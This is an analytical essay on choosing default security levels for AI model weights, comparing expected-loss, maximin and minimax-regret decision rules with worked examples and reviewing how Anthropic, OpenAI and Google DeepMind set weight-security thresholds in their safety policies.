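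How much irreversibility strengthens the case for caution depends on the size of the loss and on how much of the security spending is sunk. In the two-period example, suppose a developer that starts strong must commit part of the second period's 28 in advance and can cancel the rest if the model proves harmless. The table shows how large the committed part can be before the weak start becomes cheaper.

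| Cost of a theft | Starting strong is cheaper if the committed part is |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | below 8% |
| 1,200 | below 32% |
| 1,400 | below 56% |
| 1,600 | below 79% |
| 1,800 | any size |

At a theft cost of 1,000, a small sunk cost reverses the decision. At 1,800, starting with strong security is cheaper even if the developer can recover nothing. Estimates of the real loss are uncertain by much more than this difference. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, dividing the assumed chance of a pandemic by 100 reduced the total loss from $26 billion to $1.25 billion. A developer this unsure about the harm cannot settle the choice by working out exactly how much of its security budget it could recover.

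## What expected loss, maximin and minimax regret recommend

The calculations so far compared security levels by their expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. For a model nobody has tested, those probabilities are largely guesswork. Decision theorists have proposed two rules that don't use them. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In one simple example, the three rules recommend three different levels of security. Maximin recommends the weakest, although both it and minimax regret would seem to favour starting with strong security because they are based on what can go badly wrong.

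### Three levels of security and four situations

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer can choose basic security at no extra cost, strong security for 40 or maximal security for 150. The theft of a dangerous model costs 1,000. With probability 0.90, the model is harmless and its theft costs nothing. If the model is dangerous, exactly one attacker tries to steal it, and basic security never stops the attempt. The remaining 0.10 probability is divided among three kinds of attacker: one that strong security would stop, such as a criminal group (0.06), one that only maximal security would stop (0.03), and one that nothing would stop, such as a leading state that has made the theft a top priority (0.01).

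The table gives the developer's total loss in each situation, including what it spent on security.

| | No harm possible (0.90) | Strong security stops the attacker (0.06) | Only maximal security stops the attacker (0.03) | Nothing stops the attacker (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strong | 40 | 40 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Maximal | 150 | 150 | 150 | 1,150 |

Each level is the best choice in at least one column, so the developer needs a further rule to eliminate any of them. Decision theorists have a milder test, admissibility, which rejects an option only if another does at least as well in every situation and better in some, but it often rules out very little. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between treatments whose effects would remain uncertain even with unlimited data, and proves that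 every decision rule for such choices is admissible, "no matter how exotic".

### What each rule recommends

To find the expected loss of a level, the developer multiplies the loss in each situation by its probability and adds up the results:

Expected loss of a = sum over all situations s of p(s) × loss(a, s)

Here *a* is the security level and *p(s)* is the probability of situation *s*. The expected loss is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 for basic security, 40 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 80 for strong security, and 150 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 160 for maximal security.

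Maximin uses only the largest number in each row:

Worst loss of a = the largest loss(a, s) in any situation s

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory around this idea in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The rule is called maximin when outcomes are measured as gains, because the developer maximises the minimum gain. Statisticians also call it minimax, since applying the same rule to losses means minimising the maximum loss.

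Leonard Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, reviewed Wald's work and proposed using regret instead of the loss itself. Regret is the difference between what the developer lost and the least it could have lost in the same situation:

Regret of a in s = loss(a, s) − the smallest loss any available level would have had in s

If only maximal security would have stopped the attacker, a developer with strong security loses 1,040 when it could have lost 150, so its regret is 890. If nothing would have stopped the attacker, its regret is only the 40 it spent on security, because it would have lost the model anyway.

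| | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | **1,000** | 960 |
| Strong | **80** | 1,040 | 890 |
| Maximal | 160 | 1,150 | **150** |

Expected loss favours strong security, maximin favours basic security and minimax regret favours maximal security.

The rules also need different information. Maximin only requires the developer to rank the outcomes from best to worst, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Minimax regret requires numerical losses, because the developer has to subtract one loss from another. Expected loss requires numerical losses and probabilities.

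Economists use minimax regret today. Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recommends Wald's theory as a foundation for public decisions. Manski's lecture series *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) applies minimax regret to climate policy when experts disagree about both the climate models and how much weight future generations deserve.

### How one attacker changes the answer

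Maximin recommends basic security because the possible attackers include one that no level of security can stop. The worst case at every level is therefore a successful theft plus the developer's spending on security, so the cheapest level has the least bad worst case. This is true however large the loss from a theft would be.

If the developer decides that no attacker is unstoppable and deletes the last column, the worst losses become 1,000 for basic, 1,040 for strong and 150 for maximal security. Maximin then recommends maximal security, the most expensive level, instead of basic, the cheapest. If the developer also deletes the attacker that only maximal security stops, the worst losses are 1,000, 40 and 150, and maximin recommends strong security. The rule can therefore support any of the three levels, depending on which attackers the developer chooses to list.

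Expected loss is much steadier. An unstoppable attacker adds the same amount to the expected loss of every security level, so it cannot change their order. If the developer moves that attacker's 1% probability to the harmless case, each expected loss falls by 10 and strong security still has the lowest. Minimax regret also gives the same answer with or without the unstoppable attacker, since the only regret in that column comes from wasted money. But removing the attacker that only maximal security stops changes the answer to strong security, which then has the smallest maximum regret, at 40.

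Some of RAND's experts consider leading states unstoppable, so a developer can't assume that no such attackers exist. If the experts may be right, the table needs a column for unstoppable attackers, and maximin then recommends spending nothing on security. Without that column, maximin recommends spending almost any sum. With the other numbers fixed, the developer can calculate the highest price at which each rule still favours maximal security.

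| Rule | Maximal security is the best choice if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Maximin, with the unstoppable attacker | never the best choice |
| Expected loss | 70 |
| Minimax regret | 520 |
| Maximin, without the unstoppable attacker | 1,000 |

Maximin and minimax regret would give the same figures even if the attacker that only maximal security stops had a one-in-a-million probability. Under expected loss, an attacker that unlikely would justify spending almost nothing beyond the price of strong security.

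The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar case from Sven Ove Hansson (1997), in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save it but will do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the treatment will work, others think the lake will recover by itself, and a third group thinks it will die either way. Hansson put the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of treating the lake is then −17, since it may die anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore recommends leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret recommends treating it, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without.

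Hansson accepted the maximin answer, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits a cautious choice gives up. Minimax regret also recommends precautions that may not work, provided the possible damage is large enough. For weight security, Chisholm and Clarke have the stronger argument, because maximin can recommend leaving a dangerous model almost unguarded on the grounds that somebody might steal it anyway, which is hard to describe as cautious.

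### The break-even probability

Expected loss avoids these extremes, but only if the developer has probabilities. They may not have to be exact, because a developer choosing between two security levels only has to know whether the probability of danger is above or below a threshold.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Moving to the stronger level costs an extra amount C and lowers the chance that someone steals a dangerous model by q. A theft of a dangerous model costs L. The stronger level then prevents an expected loss of p × q × L, so it is worth buying if this is more than C. Dividing both sides by q × L gives the break-even probability:

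Break-even probability = C / (q × L)

In the example, a dangerous model is always stolen under basic security, while strong security reduces the chance of theft to 40%, so q is 0.6. Strong security therefore has a lower expected loss than basic security if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 40 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 7%. Maximal security lowers the chance of theft by another 30 percentage points for an extra 110, so it beats strong security only if the probability of danger is above about 37%. The developer's estimate of 10% is between the two thresholds, so strong security has the lowest expected loss.

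The developer can also apply the formula to one kind of attacker at a time. Strong security always stops one kind, so for that kind q is 1 and the threshold is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. The developer puts the probability of a dangerous model and such an attacker at 6%, so strong security is worth buying. The threshold for going from strong to maximal security is 110 / 1,000, or 11%. The attacker that only maximal security stops has a probability of 3%, so the upgrade is not worth buying.

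These thresholds fall as the cost of a theft rises:

| Cost of a theft | Strong beats basic if its kind of attacker has a probability above | Maximal beats strong if its kind of attacker has a probability above | Best level at the assumed 6% and 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 22% | Basic |
| 1,000 | 4% | 11% | Strong |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 2.2% | Maximal |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 0.55% | Maximal |

So the asymmetry claim is right that if a theft costs far more than security, a small chance of danger is enough to justify strong security. But the table also shows that "strong security" is too vague a recommendation. At a theft cost of 1,000, the 3% attacker does not justify maximal security, even though a successful theft would cost nearly seven times as much as preventing it.

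The threshold also depends on how well the protection works. If strong security stopped the kind of attacker it is meant to stop only half the time, the 4% threshold would double to 8%, and basic security would have the lower expected loss. If a stronger level costs 110 but lowers the chance of a 1,000 theft by only five percentage points, the threshold is 220%, so no probability of danger could make it worthwhile. This arithmetic underlies the disagreement among RAND's experts about SL4 and SL5, since their beliefs imply very different values of q.

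The prospect of learning lowers the break-even probability. In the earlier two-period example, it fell from about 11% when the developer learned nothing to 9.3% when the developer learned the truth after the first period. This drop is another way of expressing the quasi-option value.

### When ignoring probabilities is reasonable

Maximin and minimax regret are two ways to make the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry") exact. Versions of the principle differ in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference on the environment, says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The version that about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote at the 1998 Wingspread conference also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Strong security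 by default is closer to the Wingspread version, since the developer would have to justify weaker protection.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined a person in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, this person should stay in New York, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi thought people should instead estimate the probabilities as best they can and choose the option with the highest expected value to them.

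Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice but did not recommend it for everyday decisions. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Stephen Gardiner (2004) used Rawls's conditions to identify cases where precaution is reasonable. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they cannot accept. In a later paper, Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. The flight to Chicago fails the first two conditions, because airlines' safety records are well known and the passenger cares a great deal about the job.

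Climate change arguably meets all of them. Some of its possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. Gardiner argued that people also have little to gain by taking the risk, because the estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that such a loss would delay the doubling of American income per head from 2060 to 2062.

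Model weights fit the conditions less well. The probability estimates are poor, and some possible outcomes, such as a pandemic, are unacceptable. But a developer may care a great deal about what it would give up for strong security. Schelling's two-year delay hardly matters to a country over half a century, but a delay of only six months could leave a developer's newest model about level with the best open-weight ones. The conditions may fit better for a government, which cares less about which company is ahead.

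Gardiner's conditions also require that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable result. Insurance meets this requirement because a homeowner whose house burns down gets the money to rebuild it. Maximal security does not meet it if a leading state can steal the weights anyway. The conditions therefore support maximin against criminals and weaker states, which security can stop, but not against an attacker that no level of security can keep out. To decide which attackers are realistic, the developer still needs at least a rough idea of their probability.

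*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project altogether. It argues that his principle does not match people's intuitions even about central cases, that a handful of practices from navigation match them better, and that such practices cannot be arranged on a scale from weak to strong. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses Martin Peterson's argument, based on mathematical results, that a precisely stated precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Both objections count against choosing a security level by a general rule of precaution, but neither shows that a developer should use basic security. A developer can still justify strong security by the size of the loss and a rough probability.

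### Which options are on the list

Minimax regret has a weakness of its own. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others it recommends.

Suppose the developer in the example can also cancel the model and destroy the weights. Cancelling costs 1,200 if the model is harmless, because the developer gives up a profitable product, and 200 if it is dangerous, because the developer could not have sold much of it anyway. The largest regret from cancelling is 1,200, so minimax regret rules it out. But cancelling is the best response to the attacker that no level of security stops. Against that attacker, the developer would lose 200 by cancelling and 1,150 by choosing maximal security.

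| | Largest regret without the option to cancel | Largest regret with the option to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 960 | 960 |
| Strong | 890 | **890** |
| Maximal | **150** | 950 |
| Cancel the model | not available | 1,200 |

The rule now recommends strong rather than maximal security, although no probability, price or attacker has changed. Expected loss and worst loss do not have this problem because a developer can calculate them for one security level without considering the others.

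Manski, in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that a decision-maker only has to choose sensibly from the options it has, and need not be consistent across lists of options it does not face. That is a fair answer for a doctor choosing between two approved drugs, but it is less reassuring for a developer, whose staff choose which options the board sees. The board should be wary of the method if someone can change the recommended security level by adding a proposal they know the board will reject.

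Regret also depends on what the developer later finds out. A developer that chose strong security and suffered no theft may never know whether the model was harmless or the security stopped a thief. Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* extends the rule to such cases, where the decision-maker sees only the outcome and must consider every situation that could have produced it.

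Savage later became much more critical of this family of rules. The 1972 edition of Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of a rival school of statistics. By then Savage believed that rational choice requires personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes a claim.

### Probabilities nobody knows

Expected loss has the opposite weakness, since it requires numbers the developer does not have. The developer cannot learn from past thefts how likely a foreign intelligence service is to try to steal a model next year, or how likely it is that the model could help someone build a weapon. A developer that writes down 3% may forget that it was a guess. Manski calls this habit "incredible certitude". Planners who treat weak assumptions as facts may choose badly, and they fail to see the value of research that would reduce their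 uncertainty.

The break-even probability makes the decision easier because the developer can judge whether an attack is more or less likely than that threshold without settling on an exact estimate. Its experts may disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 8%, but if the threshold is 11%, they agree about what to do. In the example, a developer that buys maximal security, whatever its reason, is choosing as if the attacker that only maximal security stops had a probability above 11%. Someone who thinks that figure is absurdly high should not buy maximal security merely because minimax regret recommends it.

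Another approach applies the same worst-case reasoning to the probabilities. The developer sets a range for each probability, calculates each level's highest expected loss within those ranges, and picks the level with the lowest result. Stewart lists this rule, called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), among the conservative rules of choice. Suppose the attacker that strong security stops has a probability between 1% and 20%, the one that only maximal security stops has a probability between 0.5% and 5%, and the one that no level stops stays at 1%. The highest expected losses are then 260 for basic, 100 for strong and 160 for maximal security. The rule therefore recommends strong security, and would do so until the upper end of the second range passed 11%.

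This seems a better way to be cautious about model weights than either maximin or minimax regret. It gives weight to the chance that the developer has underestimated a threat, and the possibility of an unstoppable attacker no longer determines the recommendation. But it needs a defensible upper limit for each probability, and the choice of limit can matter as much as the choice of rule.

The limits matter most when the possible loss is enormous. If a theft causes a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, maximal security becomes worthwhile when the probability of the attacker is just over 0.011%. Nobody can reliably tell 0.01% from 0.02% for an event that has never happened. Expected loss then becomes almost as extreme as maximin, and its recommendation depends on whether the developer takes a remote scenario seriously at all.

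### How much a firm should spend

Real security budgets can take many values between basic and maximal. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of how large these budgets should be. The model uses expected loss and assumes that a firm already has some security and is considering more.

Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, and let L be the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The expected loss is then v × L. If the firm spends z more on security, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm gains:

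Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces it by less than the one before, so the firm should stop well before it has spent the whole expected loss.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a company that has a database worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach, so its expected loss is $20 million. Spending z million dollars on security lowers the chance of a breach to 20% / (1 + z). The first million halves the expected loss, saving $10 million. The second saves about $3.3 million, the third about $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. The company should therefore stop at $4 million, or 20% of the original expected loss.

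Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The limit is often lower. For functions of the form v / (αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is, the best amount as a share of expected loss is (√x − 1) / x, with x = αvL. This share has a maximum of 25%, at x = 4.

They also found that a firm should not always spend most on its most vulnerable information. In one of the two families, protecting very vulnerable information is so expensive that the firm should spend nothing on it. With one set of values, spending was worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack was between about 10% and 70%. As with the unstoppable attacker, the value of spending depends on how much it reduces the expected loss, however large that loss is to begin with.

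The 37% limit holds if the percentage of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never grows, a condition called log-convexity. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) keeps this condition in a version of the model where the attacker also chooses how much to spend. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that without log-convexity, the best amount to spend may be close to 50% of the expected loss if a finite sum can remove a threat almost entirely, even under Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. Willemson also found cases close to 100% after relaxing one technical requirement about the smoothness of S.

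Model weights may well be such a case, since closing the last of ten entrances may do more than closing the other nine. Security also comes in large steps, because a network is either connected to the outside world or not, and half of a secure data centre protects nothing. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending can increase smoothly. In the four-situation example, the best choice is strong security, which costs 40. That is 40% of the expected loss of 100 without it, which exceeds the 37% limit.

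Gordon and Loeb's model also covers only one period and a fixed chance of attack. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous investment and attacks that come in clusters. The size of the loss is a more basic difficulty. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, which they call unrealistic for catastrophes. They say that the model is not meant for national or public assets or for potentially catastrophic losses, and that a risk-averse firm should spend more. A developer should therefore not treat the 37% limit as a ceiling on security spending for its most dangerous AI models. For AI models whose theft would cost only money, the limit is a reasonable warning against spending nearly as much on security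 as the expected loss from theft.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own loss and leave out harms to outsiders, which economists call externalities. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that these externalities may lead private firms, even rational ones, to invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society.

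In the four-situation example, suppose the developer bears only 300 of the 1,000 that a theft costs, and outsiders bear the other 700.

| | Expected loss to the developer | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | **30** | 100 |
| Strong | 52 | **80** |
| Maximal | 153 | 160 |

The developer should choose basic security if it considers only its own losses, although strong security is better for society as a whole. Its private break-even probability for strong security is 40 / 300, or about 13%, compared with 4% for society. For any probability between the two, the developer and the public would want different levels of security even if they agreed about every fact. In this example, the developer would choose strong security on its own only if it bore at least two-thirds of the cost of a theft.

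*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports a later version of the Gordon–Loeb model that adds outsiders' losses to the firm's own, so the 37% limit applies to the total. If outsiders bear nine times as much as the firm, the limit on the best spending for society is ten times the firm's own limit, or more than three times its own expected loss. A company has no commercial reason to spend that much. It might do so because of its owners' values, a legal duty to pay victims or a government subsidy, and it may have promised to in its own written rules.

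Too much security also harms outsiders. If strict procedures delay a model that helps doctors or software engineers, they lose its benefits in the meantime. Suppose that strong security means a loss of 40 for the developer and another 30 for its customers. The break-even probability for society then rises from 4% to 7%, so at the assumed probability of 6%, basic security is now better for society as a whole. A regulator that counted the losses of theft victims but ignored those of customers who had to wait would therefore demand too much security.

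## The default levels AI developers have set

Developers have mostly chosen their own default levels, in published policies that link stronger protection to more dangerous model abilities. Each company also has to decide what it will do when its tests are inconclusive. That choice shows roughly how it weighs the risk of too much security against the risk of too little, even though the policies do not mention maximin or expected loss.

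### Stronger security unless tests rule out the danger

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied from May 2025 until February 2026. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a different scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5. ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 security was meant to stop most criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined but expected its security to stop states. Each level also included deployment protections against misuse by customers.

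Anthropic required ASL-3 protection for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could keep a model at ASL-2 only by showing that it was sufficiently far below this threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

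Anthropic had to account for theft in its evidence. It tested versions of the model without refusal training, since a thief could remove that training, and gave testers the kind of tools and expertise a realistic attacker would have. It also left a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it, though it admitted that such improvements were very difficult to estimate.

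Anthropic in effect set the probability of danger in the break-even formula to 1 unless it had good evidence that the probability was low. It had weighed risks and benefits when it wrote the standards, but it did not compare costs and losses again for each model. Of the rules in the previous section, this approach is closest to Γ-maximin, because Anthropic acted on the highest probability of danger that its tests could not rule out. It differed from maximin because doubt about one threshold raised protection by only one level, and Anthropic then had to assess separately whether the model needed ASL-4.

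Anthropic applied its strict treatment of doubt only once full testing of a model began. It ran full tests if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. A model that met neither condition normally kept its existing level without further tests. Full testing was supposed to end within about a month, and a dangerous model could remain under ASL-2 security during that time.

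Once Anthropic had found a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would not train others of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. This safeguard could not apply while the first such model was in training, so the default during that time was effectively whatever security level its predecessors had needed.

Anthropic also said that if it could not protect a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would first try a faster substitute, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and would delete the weights if that failed. Deletion is the option to cancel from the earlier example. Anthropic expected to need it rarely, because a substitute would usually be available.

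### The first use of the rule

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 to be sufficient, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to give its next top model stronger protection whether or not tests had shown a need for it. The company wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

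Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but had not established that it did. In its public announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

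The security part consisted of more than 100 new controls. Anyone who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Staff computers blocked unapproved software. The most unusual measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would make them slow to steal, giving the company a chance to notice. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security, at the lower end of the 5–10% the company had expected ASL-3 to require.

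Fourteen months after the activation, Anthropic's policy was to maintain or improve these protections. This does not disprove the premise that developers can relax strong security for a harmless model, since newer models had become more capable in the meantime. But the tests had also not become clear enough to justify relaxing the protections.

### The attackers that ASL-3 left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security did not cover state programmes that targeted the company specifically, or about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that brings a science graduate up to a basic standard in weapons work.

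This amounts to deleting the columns for the strongest attackers from the previous section's table. It is more justifiable to delete a column because the attacker can do little harm with the model than because the attacker is hard to stop. But Anthropic's reason covers only what the state itself would do with weapons. A foreign laboratory could still use the stolen model in its AI research, and a state could lose control of its copy.

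The exclusion of some employees is harder to defend. Version 2.2 left out "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Access controls still made theft by such employees more difficult, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it was well protected against the people best placed to take the weights.

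Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. It said the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Customers were more likely to cause this by finding a general way around the safeguards than an employee was by stealing the weights, which few employees could do. But a single employee who posts the weights online also gives large numbers of people a model without safeguards. If both events did equal harm at first, the theft would do more in the end, because Anthropic can close a loophole in its own product but cannot take back a posted file. The lower probability of theft therefore does not by itself make it the smaller risk.

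RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, despite the similar names.

### Why Anthropic changed the rule

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company said that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost and that the old policy had pushed it to develop better safeguards, but it gave three reasons for the change.

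Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in capability tests. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

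This reduces the quasi-option value of strong security. In the two-period example, starting with strong security was cheaper only if the developer had more than a 71% chance of learning the truth after the first period. Anthropic's experience suggests that the chance may be much lower for biological weapons. A company can still learn something about its next model from a late result, but the result saves little money on the model it was meant to assess. Strong security may still be right, but a developer would have to justify it by the size of the loss.

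Anthropic's second reason was political. It had hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and ambiguous results made a weak case for joint action.

Third, Anthropic did not think it could meet the higher levels by itself. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 would probably require government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

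Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations alone. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July 2026, explains this as a collective action problem. It says that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

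An invented example with three developers shows when this argument works for weight security. Their models are equally capable, and each developer has a 0.3 chance of a theft under weak security. Strong security costs 28 and stops all thefts. If the models are dangerous, the first theft causes a loss of 1,000 and later ones add nothing. With weak security everywhere, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If one developer upgrades, the chance falls only to 0.51, because thieves can still steal from the other two.

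| Who upgrades | Reduction in the chance of a theft | Cost | Break-even probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with no comparable rivals | 0.300 | 28 | 9% |
| One of three equal developers | 0.147 | 28 | 19% |
| All three together | 0.657 | 84 | 13% |

If the probability of danger is 15%, all three developers should upgrade together, but upgrading alone would cost a developer more than the losses it prevented, even if it counted every victim's loss as its own. So Anthropic's argument does not depend on developers being selfish, and it supports common rules for the industry.

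The argument is weaker for a company whose model is ahead of the others. Thieves cannot get the same abilities elsewhere, so the first row applies to that company. The argument also gives every developer an excuse, since each can point to the weak security of the other two. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in its governance, must both approve the report justifying a decision to go ahead if that decision relies heavily on the harm rivals would do anyway.

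### From a threshold to a comparison of costs

The change is clearest in the security each version prescribes for the weights. The thresholds differ in wording, so the rows match only approximately.

| What the model can do | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4, recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 security | At least the existing ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
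| Help well-resourced teams develop more advanced weapons | Probably ASL-4 security | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Sharply accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4 security, to stop states | Ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers | Roughly SL4 |

In the first row, Anthropic plans to do at least as much as it recommends to others. In the last row, its recommendation requires security against states, but its own plan is only to investigate how to achieve it. Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that even teams backed by leading states could not do much more harm by stealing the weights, and it thinks SL4 would probably be enough. Even this recommendation may be too low, because SL4 does not cover those states' top-priority operations.

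Version 3.4 also has no threshold for hacking. Version 2.2 had listed hacking as an ability to keep under review but set no security level for it. Yet hacking was the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to an expected-loss calculation than the old rule was. It also fits the definition of a theft's cost as the extra harm it causes, because Anthropic may take into account what other developers' models make possible anyway. But the comparison does not use explicit probabilities, so outsiders cannot calculate a break-even point from it.

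Under version 2.2, a lack of evidence led to stronger protection, but under two promises in version 3.4, it leaves Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic promises to delay development if it is about to have a model capable of automating AI research, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards, with delays if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all of them can show their risks are contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether these conditions hold. It can still be more cautious than the promises require, as it was when it delayed a training run in November 2026.

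Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The old promise was still strong. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Karnofsky is right that nobody outside the company could enforce this, but a promise that a company can revise may still affect what it does, since breaking it in public is embarrassing. Anthropic itself credited the old policy with making safeguards a requirement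 for launching models. It hopes to keep that pressure by publishing goals and grading its own progress on them, but missing a goal does not stop a launch.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards, including security controls, before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, and OpenAI said it would halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

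OpenAI has also treated doubt as a reason for caution. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent with the protections for High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic made a similar decision about Opus 4. But deployment is a late deadline for securing weights, because a thief can steal them during training.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The company sets an alert threshold for its tests below the danger level, so that it can respond before a model becomes dangerous. A warning sign triggers stronger measures under this approach, while under version 2.2 of Anthropic's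 policy, failing to show that a model was safe was enough. The difference matters most for models whose abilities the tests underestimate, since these may never set off the alert. Developers also disagree about the right level of security. Anthropic applies ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop stronger attackers than SL2 is, to a danger similar to one for which DeepMind recommends SL2.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind share Anthropic's collective action argument. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

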